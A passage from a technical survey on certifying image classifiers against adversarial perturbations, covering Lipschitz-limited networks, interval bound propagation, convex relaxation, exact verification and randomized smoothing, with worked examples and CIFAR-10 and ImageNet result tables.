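|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
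| ImageNet | LipNeXt | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt network for a radius of 1. It reached 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network, but its clean accuracy was only 41.0%.

Size alone does not always raise certified accuracy. Without generated images in the training data, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 85.0%, but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues saw certified accuracy fall again when they scaled the network up further, which they attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding generated images reversed the trend. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% of certified accuracy.

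### Rescaling a score and reshaping it

Small gradients alone do not make these networks robust. Béthune and colleagues note that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions or its adversarial examples.

They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 images with random labels until it fitted 99.96% of them. The slope limit did not stop the network from memorizing the labels. Random labels often put very similar images in different classes, and no classifier that fits both images can have a radius larger than half the distance between them.

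Ordinary and certified networks differ in how large their margins are relative to their slopes. For the photograph from the first section, the ResNet-56's margin fell by an average of about 146 per unit of distance on the way to the boundary. Dividing the network's scores by 146 reduces that average slope to 1 and the margin to 0.07, about a fifth of the certified network's margin.

One gradient step fools many random networks, although their score gradients have a length of only about 1. A linear score with random weights and a gradient of length 1 is a 1-Lipschitz network. If pixel values are typically around 0.5, the size of its score on a CIFAR-10 image is also typically around 0.5. It therefore certifies a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, for roughly four out of five draws of the weights.

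This shows that the usual radii are small, no larger than the perturbations that typically fool random networks. The random score's predictions are independent of the labels, so with two classes its certified accuracy would be only about 40%. Certified training has to produce margins in favour of the correct class, but it does not need to make the gradient smaller than the random score's.

Dividing the scores by a constant never changes the certified radius, but changing their shape can. Replacing the earlier score clip(10x, −1, 1) with x keeps the same decision boundary, but the score now rises at a constant rate instead of only near the boundary. At x = 1, this raises the slope-based certificate from 0.1 to 1.

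| Score | Slope at x = 1, towards the boundary | Steepest slope | Margin at x = 1 | Certified radius | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clip(10x, −1, 1) | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| clip(10x, −1, 1)/10 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two scores have the same maximum slope, but one has a certified radius ten times as large as the other's. The score with the largest certified radius also has the largest gradient at the data, relative to its margin.

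### Scores that measure distance

The score x has the best possible shape for its boundary because it equals the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Such a score is called a signed distance function, and one exists for boundaries of almost any shape in any number of dimensions.

The signed distance to the decision boundary has a slope of at most 1. If two inputs are on the same side, the triangle inequality implies that their distances to the boundary differ by at most the distance between them. If they are on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to it add up to at most the length of that line. Where the gradient exists, the slope is also at least 1, because a step straight towards the nearest boundary point reduces the distance by exactly the length of the step.

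Dividing the margin by the slope therefore gives the exact distance to the boundary, and so does the first-order estimate, which uses only the gradient at the input. The first-order estimate is also exact for a linear classifier, but here the boundary can be highly curved. Béthune and colleagues point out that one gradient step of length |s(x)| takes the input to the boundary, so a one-step attack works as well as any other. Since every signed distance function has a gradient of length 1, all the variation in robustness comes from the margin.

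Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, formalizes this idea for any number of classes. A certification method is complete on a family of functions if, for every decision boundary the family can produce, some function in the family has that boundary and lets the method certify every robust input. Leino proves that the method of dividing the margin by a global Lipschitz constant is complete on the family of all Lipschitz functions.

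The proof gives the predicted class a score equal to d(x), the distance from x to the boundary, and gives every other class a score of zero. The difference between any two class scores changes by at most the distance the input moves, by the same argument as for two classes. The predicted class leads by d(x), so the method certifies a radius of d(x). Certifying this full distance requires a Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes. The formula with √2, which uses one constant for the whole list of scores, would certify only d(x)/√2.

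A local bound can be much tighter than a global one for a given score function, but completeness means that a single global slope can still be enough for good certificates, because every boundary has a score function for which the global bound is exact. The theorem doesn't help find such a score function, since computing d(x) for a trained network is the hard problem that certification is meant to avoid. It also doesn't move the boundary, so even a ResNet-56 with a perfectly reshaped score function would get a certificate of at most about 0.07 on the photograph.

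Leino also proves that the method is not complete for piecewise linear networks, such as those built from linear layers with ReLU or MaxMin units.

The counterexample is a boundary with a right-angled corner. The score max(x₁, x₂) is negative when both coordinates are negative and positive when either is positive, and its slope is 1. At (0.4, 0.4), the nearest boundary point is the corner at the origin, 0.57 away. The input is therefore robust at a radius of 0.5, but its score is 0.4, so the certificate only covers a radius of 0.4. The inputs whose nearest boundary point is the corner, exactly 0.5 away, form an arc of a circle, and no piecewise-linear score can be constant along it.

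The gap widens with dimension. Suppose d perpendicular surfaces meet at a corner, with a cube of side ε just outside it. The score max(x₁, …, x_d) certifies no point inside the cube at radius ε, but 21% of the cube is robust at that radius in two dimensions, and 99.75% is in ten.

A piecewise-linear network can approximate the curve with many short straight pieces, but this requires more units. Leino trained networks on points placed around the two-dimensional corner. Two hidden units are enough to represent a boundary that is robust for every point, but only a network with 200 units came close to certifying them all. Networks with fewer units tended to learn a blunter corner. Leino suggests using smooth activation functions to avoid this problem.

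The theorem does not strictly apply to BRONet or LipNeXt. Both contain a pooling step that takes the l2 norm over positions in the image, so their scores can be constant along curves. This does not establish whether the scores curve where the certificates require it.

### Does a slope limit cost accuracy?

Lassance and colleagues objected to global slope limits because they expected sharp changes near class boundaries. Others have argued that Lipschitz networks can't represent enough functions to classify well.

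Béthune and colleagues reply that the limit restricts how fast the score rises, not the shape of the boundary. Like Yang and colleagues, they prove that a perfect classifier with a limited slope exists whenever the classes are separated. As a demonstration, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce a boundary shaped like a Koch snowflake, a figure with corners on top of corners. The distinction between score and boundary also answers the point about sharpness, because the predicted class can switch abruptly at the boundary while the score passes gradually through zero.

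They blame the poor accuracy of earlier Lipschitz networks partly on the default loss with τ = 1. After tuning the loss, they reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small 1-Lipschitz network that had no residual connections. However, when they varied τ, accuracy rose only as robustness fell.

The two largest LipNeXt networks for ImageNet support their view. Both have the same architecture and slope limit, but clean accuracy was 57.0% for the network trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% for the one trained for a radius of 1. The larger margins, rather than the shared slope limit, can explain this difference of 16 percentage points.

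Even 57.0% is far below the 84.19% that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' ordinary Swin Transformer reached. One reason may be that designers enforce the limit on each layer, and a network of 1-Lipschitz layers may be unable to represent some 1-Lipschitz scores.

The absolute value is the standard example. Its slope is never more than 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2, and the last layer adds two values, which can stretch distances by another √2. The product of the layer constants is therefore 2, twice the maximum slope of the function. A MaxMin network avoids this gap. It divides (x, −x) by √2, sorts the pair, and divides the difference by √2, which also gives |x| without any layer stretching distances.

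The problem is much worse in the l-infinity norm. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) studies datasets whose inputs are lists of d zeros and ones. Any two different inputs are an l-infinity distance of 1 apart, so there is always a classifier with a 1-Lipschitz score that can certify a radius of 1/2. But the paper proves that on some very simple datasets of this kind, no standard Lipschitz network can certify a radius above 1/(2d). A standard network here has linear layers, each limited to a slope of 1, and activation functions that act on one value at a time.

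A single linear layer shows why. Suppose the task is to detect whether any input value is 1. To be 1-Lipschitz in the l-infinity norm, a linear score needs weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, so at least one of the d weights is no larger than 1/d. Changing that input from 0 to 1 raises the score by at most 1/d. The decision threshold must lie between these two scores, so the certified radius can be at most half the gap, or 1/(2d). With 784 inputs, that is about 0.0006 instead of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues show that adding more standard layers doesn't help.

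The function max(x₁, …, x_d) solves the task with a slope of 1, but standard Lipschitz networks can't approximate it. Zhang and colleagues prove that any such network has a worst error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) on inputs between 0 and 1. Always answering 1/2 gives a worst error of 1/2.

Networks that sort values or take maximums avoid this limitation. MaxMin networks compare only two values at a time, so for some of these tasks their depth must grow in proportion to d. In l-infinity-distance networks, each unit measures the l-infinity distance between its input and a stored vector, and two layers can represent every function of zeros and ones. A perfect classifier can satisfy the slope bound, so standard Lipschitz networks fail here because of their building blocks.

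A slope limit may also require more parameters. In *A universal law of robustness via isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke proved that, under mild assumptions about the data, a highly accurate model with a small Lipschitz constant needs many more parameters than one without that limit. According to Leino, the extra factor grows with the dimension of the input. The law makes sense only for outputs of a fixed size, such as labels of −1 and 1, because otherwise dividing the scores by a constant would lower the Lipschitz constant without adding parameters.

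Despite its title, the law limits only the Lipschitz constant, not robustness itself. A network with too few parameters must be steep somewhere, so its global slope cannot give a large certificate. The network could still be robust if the steep places are far from the data, as with clip(10x, −1, 1). In Leino's corner example, the network also needs extra units just to certify a boundary that is already robust.

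Larger Lipschitz networks have done better in practice when they had enough data. On 400 ImageNet classes, widening LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. The law would predict these gains, but they are weak evidence for it because ordinary networks also improve with size.

Lai and colleagues argue that Lipschitz networks have limited capacity and therefore can't give every training image a large margin. They measure capacity by how well a family of networks can fit random labels with a given margin. Their upper bound on this capacity is proportional to the slope limit divided by the margin, so the argument concerns large margins rather than accuracy as such.

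The bound is also very loose. A CIFAR-10 image has an l2 length of roughly 30 when pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is well over 100 for a margin of 0.2, but the capacity it limits can never exceed 1. Logit annealing works in practice, but this calculation does not show how large a margin a Lipschitz network can achieve.

Some of the remaining gap may come from components these networks lack. Brau and colleagues note that attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. To their knowledge, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

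### From l2 to l-infinity

The certified accuracies for BRONet and LipNeXt apply to l2 perturbations, while much of the research on attacks uses l-infinity limits such as 8/255. Changing each of d input values by at most t gives a perturbation of l2 length at most t√d, so an l2 certificate of radius r guarantees an l-infinity radius of r/√d. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4, so an l2 certificate of 36/255 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 0.65/255, less than one brightness step.

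The same conclusion follows from the dual norms. A two-class score that is 1-Lipschitz in l2 has a gradient whose l2 norm is at most 1. The gradient's l1 norm, which determines the effect of an l-infinity attack, can still reach √d if the gradient is spread evenly over all d input values. An l2 slope limit therefore does not rule out the √d that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived for untrained networks.

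The true l-infinity radius may be larger. If only 100 entries of the gradient were ever nonzero, its l1 norm could not exceed 10, and the same margin would guarantee an l-infinity radius of 3.6/255. But an l2 certificate does not measure how the gradient is spread across its entries.

Guaranteeing an l-infinity radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 by converting an l2 certificate would take an l2 radius of 1.74, about four times the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 results. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* nevertheless reports that converting l2 certificates from randomized smoothing has given state-of-the-art l-infinity certificates.

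In the other direction, a perturbation of l2 length t changes no single value by more than t, so an l-infinity certificate of 8/255 guarantees an l2 radius of only 8/255. The two kinds of certificate cover very different changes to an image. An l2 certificate of 36/255 covers a change of 36 brightness steps in one colour value, but not a change of one step in every value, which has an l2 length of about 55/255.

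## Networks certified by bounding their outputs over a box

An l2 slope limit gives weak protection against l-infinity perturbations, so most researchers who want l-infinity certificates instead compute how low the margin can go within the perturbation ball, regardless of its slope there. This ball is a box because the attacker can change each input value by at most ε.

### Interval bound propagation

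The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes a range of possible values for every neuron, one layer at a time. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes each range by its centre and radius. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns the centres c into Wc + b and the radii r into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values cover the worst case, in which all the changes in the inputs push the neuron in the same direction. A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so IBP applies it to the two ends of the range.

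Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and the score

s(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1.2.

At (1, 1) the score is 2 − 0 − 1.2 = 0.8. For ε = 0.25, the calculation goes as follows:

- The inputs have centres 1 and 1, and radii of 0.25.
- The hidden neurons receive values with centres 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 − 1 = 0. Both radii are 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the ranges are [1.5, 2.5] and [−0.5, 0.5].
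- The ReLUs leave the first range unchanged and cut the second to [0, 0.5].
- The lowest possible score is 1.5 − 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.2.

The bound is negative, so IBP gives no certificate, even though the true minimum in the box is 0.3. IBP treats the neurons as if they had separate inputs, so it combines two worst cases that cannot happen together. The first neuron outputs 1.5 only at (0.75, 0.75), where the second outputs 0, and the second outputs 0.5 only at (1.25, 0.75), where the first outputs 2.

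### Convex relaxation and exact verification

A ReLU is stable if its input keeps the same sign throughout the box, which makes it linear there. Otherwise it is unstable. A convex relaxation encloses each unstable ReLU between straight lines. If the input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). The method then substitutes these lines backwards through the layers to get a linear bound in terms of the original inputs.

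In the example, the second neuron's output is at most 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.25. The score is therefore at least 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 1.45, which is never below 0.05 in the box. This proves robustness where interval bounds failed, because the new bound preserves how both neurons depend on the same inputs.

Relaxations differ mainly in the lower line, as *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) describes. DeepZ uses a line through the origin parallel to the upper one. CROWN uses either zero or z, depending on which end of the range is farther from zero.

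Exact verification splits the problem into cases instead. When x₁ ≤ x₂, the second neuron outputs zero and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 1.2. When x₁ ≥ x₂, the score is 2x₂ − 1.2. Both expressions are linear and have a minimum of 0.3 in the box. With n unstable ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ cases, so practical verifiers use branch and bound. They split on one ReLU, apply a relaxation to each half, and split again only where the bound is still too weak.

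Verifying these networks can take a long time. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, spent 1,311 hours verifying a set of CIFAR-10 networks from one training method, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Reducing the limit to 100 seconds cut the total to 208 hours without changing which networks performed best.

### Bounding the gradient over the same box

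*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) bounds the gradient rather than the output. It starts from the inequality behind Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem, which states that within the box, the score can fall by at most ε times the largest l1 norm of its gradient there.

They contrast this with defences that reduce the gradient only at the training points. They warn that such defences produce sharp curvature near those points, so the gradient there no longer predicts what happens a short distance away. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later saw a milder version of this in their penalized network.

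For a network with one hidden layer, the gradient is a sum of one term per neuron, each multiplied by the slope of that neuron's activation function. For a ReLU this slope is 0 or 1. Raghunathan and colleagues let every slope take any value from 0 to 1 and look for the combination that gives the gradient the largest l1 norm. This problem resembles MAXCUT, an NP-hard problem about dividing a graph in two, so they use the standard semidefinite relaxation for MAXCUT, which gives an upper bound on the norm in reasonable time.

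The bound depends only on the weights, not the image, because it allows combinations of slopes that no input in the box produces. It therefore limits the slope over the whole input space, although the method finds this limit by optimization instead of building it into the layers. Training with the bound as a penalty gave an MNIST network with 4.2% error on clean digits and a proof that no attack with ε = 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. Melis and colleagues have since used output bounds to certify 98.53% of test digits at the same radius with a seven-layer network.

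### When the score is linear over the box

Suppose the score is linear throughout the box, with gradient g. As for any linear classifier, its lowest value in the box is exactly

s(x) − ε‖g‖₁.

A correct prediction is robust if and only if ε‖g‖₁ is smaller than the margin. Exact verification and the gradient bound reduce to this comparison, so the first-order explanation is exact. Convex relaxation also reduces to it in a ReLU network whose units are all stable over the box.

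Interval bound propagation (IBP) may certify a smaller radius than the true one. At (2, 1), both neurons in the example are active throughout a box of radius 0.4, and the score simplifies to 2x₂ − 1.2. The gradient is (0, 2), with an l1 norm of 2, and the margin is 0.8, so the true radius is 0.4. The contributions of x₁ through the two neurons cancel in the exact calculation, but IBP adds their magnitudes, as if the gradient had an l1 norm of 4, and certifies a radius of only 0.2.

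### A steep dip that does no harm

The two kinds of certificate can give very different answers when the score is not linear. Consider

s(x) = 1 − 100 ReLU(x − 0.01) + 100 ReLU(x − 0.011)

at x = 0. The score equals 1 up to x = 0.01, drops with a slope of −100 until x = 0.011, and stays at 0.9 from there on. The steep part is only 0.001 wide, so it costs a tenth of the margin. No perturbation of any size changes the prediction.

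The gradient theorem certifies a radius of 0.01. In a larger box the steepest slope is 100, and dividing the margin by it gives 1/100 = 0.01 again. IBP certifies any radius below 0.02. For a radius ε above 0.01, the first ReLU outputs at most ε − 0.01 and the second at least 0, so the score is at least 1 − 100(ε − 0.01) = 2 − 100ε, which is positive when ε < 0.02. DeepZ certifies radii up to about 0.023. Exact verification checks the three possible cases (both ReLUs off, only the first on, both on), finds a minimum score of 0.9, and certifies any radius.

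Small gradients throughout the ball are sufficient for robustness but not necessary, because a steep slope can change the prediction only if it continues far enough to reduce the margin to zero.

IBP isn't always better than the gradient theorem, though. An earlier section wrote the score clip(10x, −1, 1) as ReLU(10x + 1) − ReLU(10x − 1) − 1. At x = 1 both ReLUs are on and their slopes cancel, but IBP adds their magnitudes, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 20ε and a radius of only 0.05. The same function can be written as 1 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(10x + 1)). Here the outer ReLU is off around x = 1, so small changes in the inner one don't affect the output, and IBP certifies every radius below 1, the true distance to the boundary.

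| Score and input | Gradient over the ball | IBP | DeepZ | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input example at (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.4 |
| Dip at 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.023 | No limit |
| clip(10x, −1, 1) as a difference of ReLUs, at 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| clip(10x, −1, 1) as nested ReLUs, at 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows describe identical classifiers, with the same gradient wherever it exists. An IBP certificate depends on both the score and how the network computes it. Training can therefore raise certified accuracy by changing the function or by finding weights that give tighter intervals.

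### Training with interval bounds

IBP training computes the usual loss from the lower bounds on the margins, which gives an upper bound on the worst loss in the box. Training normally starts with ε near zero and raises it gradually, because the bounds are very loose at first.

Relaxations give better bounds than IBP for an ordinary network, but training with them can produce lower certified accuracy. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Jovanović and colleagues reached 86.8% certified accuracy with IBP training, 70.2% with CROWN and 69.8% with DeepZ, using the same network. They prove that a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse if training always found the best weights, so the gap must come from failing to find those weights. IBP avoids two problems that tighter relaxations have in training. CROWN's lower line jumps from one choice to the other when a small weight change shifts a neuron's range,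 and the loss jumps with it. Other tight relaxations react in complicated ways to changes in the weights.

*On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves that IBP training of a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network reaches zero certified training error with high probability. The proof requires the perturbation radius to be below a very small limit, which shrinks as the training set grows. Above that limit it gives no guarantee, however wide the network is.

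Networks also become specialized to the bounding method used to train them. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a network on MNIST with IBP and verified it at ε = 0.3 in three ways. IBP left 10.68% of the test digits misclassified or uncertified, CROWN left 65.26%, and a relaxation equivalent to DeepZ left 97.77%.

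CROWN usually gives tighter bounds than IBP, but it can give looser ones, even for a single neuron. Let s(x) = ReLU(x) + 0.1, with x between −1 and 1.5. IBP gives a lower bound of 0.1, which is the true minimum. CROWN replaces the ReLU, which is never negative, with the line y = x. That line falls to −1 at x = −1, so CROWN's lower bound is −0.9.

### Inside the perturbation ball

Mao and colleagues measure how loose the intervals are with a ratio they call tightness. For a ReLU network and a very small box, tightness equals the l1 norm of the score's gradient divided by the norm that IBP implicitly uses. In the example at (2, 1), the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5. The table gives their results for small CIFAR-10 networks, with certified accuracy in percent. IBP-R is adversarial training with a weak interval penalty, and SABR applies IBP only to a smaller box around an attacked image.

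| Training | Tightness, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.001 | – | 0.007 | – |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 31.0 |

In the adversarially trained network at 2/255, IBP overestimates the gradient by a factor of about 1,000. IBP could therefore fail to certify such a network even if its gradients were small enough to make it robust.

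High tightness restricts a network's weights and comes with lower accuracy. In a two-layer linear network, the intervals are exact only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. If every weight is nonzero, this condition leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² input-output signs free in a network with d inputs and d outputs, or 19 out of 100 for d = 10. Random weights are far from meeting the condition, with a tightness of about 0.056 for a hidden layer of 500 units. IBP training imposes something close to it, and clean accuracy at 2/255 was 63.0%, compared with 81.2% for adversarial training.

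At 2/255, the networks with the best certified accuracy have low tightness and rely on an exact verifier, which works because few of their ReLUs are unstable. Mao and colleagues report that about 1% are unstable for typical networks and radii in this field. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared training methods on MNIST by adding noise to each image 50 times and counting the ReLUs that switched. At ε = 0.1, an IBP-trained network had about a third as many unstable ReLUs as one trained with EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training. Both had far fewer than an ordinary network.

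With so few unstable ReLUs, the scores should be close to linear over the ball. Another result from the work on tightness supports this. In a small MNIST network, the tightness computed from the slopes at the image alone was within about 0.5% of the exact value for boxes up to ε = 0.05, and within 2.2% at ε = 0.1. If the scores are nearly linear, a certificate implies that ε‖g‖₁ is at most slightly above the margin, so the first-order explanation should be nearly right inside the ball. This conclusion is inferred from counts and ratios rather than from direct measurements of gradients. Also, if 1% of the ReLUs in a network with 100,000 were unstable, there would still be 1,000 unstable ones, and two are enough to produce the dip.

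IBP training also switches many neurons off. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) points out that a ReLU that stays off throughout the ball drops out of the local Lipschitz constant, along with its weights. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, some newer methods in the CTBENCH comparison switched off more neurons than IBP and had higher clean and certified accuracy, although researchers had assumed that inactive neurons hurt accuracy by wasting capacity.

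Smaller weights are not the explanation. Zhang and colleagues tracked the norm of one layer in a small MNIST network while ε rose from 0 to 0.3. With CROWN-IBP, which computes interval bounds for the hidden layers and a CROWN bound for the output, the norm grew throughout training. With a linear relaxation alone, it stayed flat and then fell slightly from about ε = 0.2, while the verified error climbed.

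One-step adversarial training can cause a sudden collapse, as in the Swin Transformer trained on FGSM examples. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) found that adding a term based on interval bounds can prevent this in a variety of settings. A penalty on the size of the network's output bounds, which takes less compute, had a similar effect. Both terms cover the whole ball, whereas a one-step attack tests a single point in it. The benefit was much more limited on harder datasets.

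### Between the classes

Nobody appears to have measured how steep IBP-trained networks are between classes, and theory does not settle the question. Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof that networks certifiable with IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, including functions with very steep transitions. For example, IBP certifies the nested form of clip(kx, −1, 1) at x = 1 for every radius below 1, however large k is.

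Certified robustness does not require steep transitions between classes. If a score has a margin of 1 at an image and is linear over a ball of radius 8/255 around it, the image is still robust when the gradient has an l1 norm of almost 32. The score needs a slope of only 9.4 to go from 1 to −1 between the two closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes. A certified network could therefore be steeper around its data than between classes.

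Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can even approximate the steepest slope, or Lipschitz constant, well in the worst case. Their exact method took 69 seconds on average for networks with three hidden layers of 20 units that distinguished the digits 1 and 7, over boxes of radius 0.1. Multiplying the layers' norms overestimated the constant by 213%, and taking the largest gradient at random points underestimated it by 42%. On a synthetic dataset, training on FGSM examples lowered the constant more than any other method they tried, while penalizing large weights raised it above that of an unregularized network.

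*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) computes upper bounds on local Lipschitz constants for larger networks. The method first bounds every neuron's input over the ball, which shows which ReLUs have slope 0, which have slope 1 and which could have either. It then propagates linear bounds through the gradient calculation, as a relaxation does through the network. Centring the ball halfway between two images of different classes would give an upper bound on the slope there. A lower estimate is easier to get, since it only requires computing gradients along the line between the images.

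### Certified accuracy at 2/255 and 8/255

The best recent methods mix interval bounds with adversarial training. MTL-IBP minimizes a weighted sum of the IBP loss and the loss on attacked images. CC-DIST, De Palma's method, also trains the network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained teacher. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the network to imitate the teacher's predicted probabilities instead. SortNet belongs to the family of networks whose slope is limited everywhere. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracies, in percent, that Melis and colleagues list.

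| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

AD-CERT's certified accuracy is close to its accuracy under attack, which was 68.39% at 2/255 and 36.69% at 8/255. The verifier left at most about 3.3 and 0.9 percentage points undecided. The adversarially trained teachers had higher accuracy under attack, 72.41% and 41.99%, and much higher clean accuracy, 88.67% and 73.55%. Better verification of the AD-CERT networks could not close this gap, because training for certificates produces networks that make more mistakes.

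Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparing single networks is misleading, because every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They tuned each method automatically and compared the best trade-offs it could reach. At radius 2/255, tuned SABR beat earlier published results by more than one percentage point in both clean and certified accuracy. At 8/255, the methods differed little, and plain IBP was still among the best when clean accuracy mattered most. They conclude that progress at the larger radius has stalled. They also found that tuning on the test set, a common practice, inflates results. Networks tuned on separate validation images always had worse trade-offs.

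SortNet certifies about 4.5 percentage points more images at 8/255 than any of the interval-based networks, but it falls well behind the newer ones at 2/255. Its slope limit applies between classes as well as around the data, so the network with the best certified accuracy at 8/255 in this comparison has no transitions steeper than that limit.

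## Classifiers certified by averaging over random noise

Slope limits and interval bounds both track how each layer of a network can change a perturbation. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's predictions, so it can certify a classifier with any architecture. Most later work builds on the version in Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

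### A vote under noise

The method starts from an ordinary network, called the base classifier. It makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and runs the base classifier on all of them. The smoothed classifier predicts the class that the base classifier outputs most often.

Let p be the winning class's share of the vote, averaged over all possible noise, and let q be the runner-up's share. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier's prediction is constant within an l2 distance of

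R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, 97.7% of a normal distribution lies below the point two standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. With two classes, q is 1 − p and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p). If the noise σ is 0.5 and the vote share p is 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

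The two-class formula is also safe with more than two classes, because q can never exceed 1 − p, but it can certify a much smaller radius than the full formula. If the winner has 45% of the vote and the runner-up 10%, the two-class formula certifies nothing, while the full formula gives a radius of 0.29 at the same noise level.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to count its votes. From this count they calculate a lower bound on p that is correct with at least 99.9% probability, so for each image there is up to a 0.1% chance that the procedure returns too large a radius.

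The number of noisy copies also limits the radius that can be certified. If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies, and took 0.15 seconds with 100.

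### Why the smoothed score cannot be steep

The first-order explanation could refer here to the gradient of the base classifier's score or of the vote share. The score may be arbitrarily steep or even jump, but the vote share always changes gradually, because moving the input slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, has a slope of at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. With two classes, the decision boundary is where p = 0.5 and Φ⁻¹(p) = 0. Dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by its slope limit gives σΦ⁻¹(p), which is Cohen and colleagues' radius.

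Among base classifiers that give a class the same vote share, the proof identifies the one whose share changes fastest when the input moves in some direction u. Moving the input along u makes noisy copies further forward more likely and those further back less likely. The share therefore changes fastest if all the votes for the class come from the copies furthest forward. Otherwise, moving a vote from a copy further back to one further forward would make the share change faster without altering its current value.

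The worst case is thus a linear base classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to u. Its vote share at a distance t from the boundary is Φ(t/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Applying Φ⁻¹ gives t/σ, which has a slope of 1/σ, so no base classifier can exceed that slope. Nobody can improve the radius formula using the vote share alone, since the base classifier might be linear.

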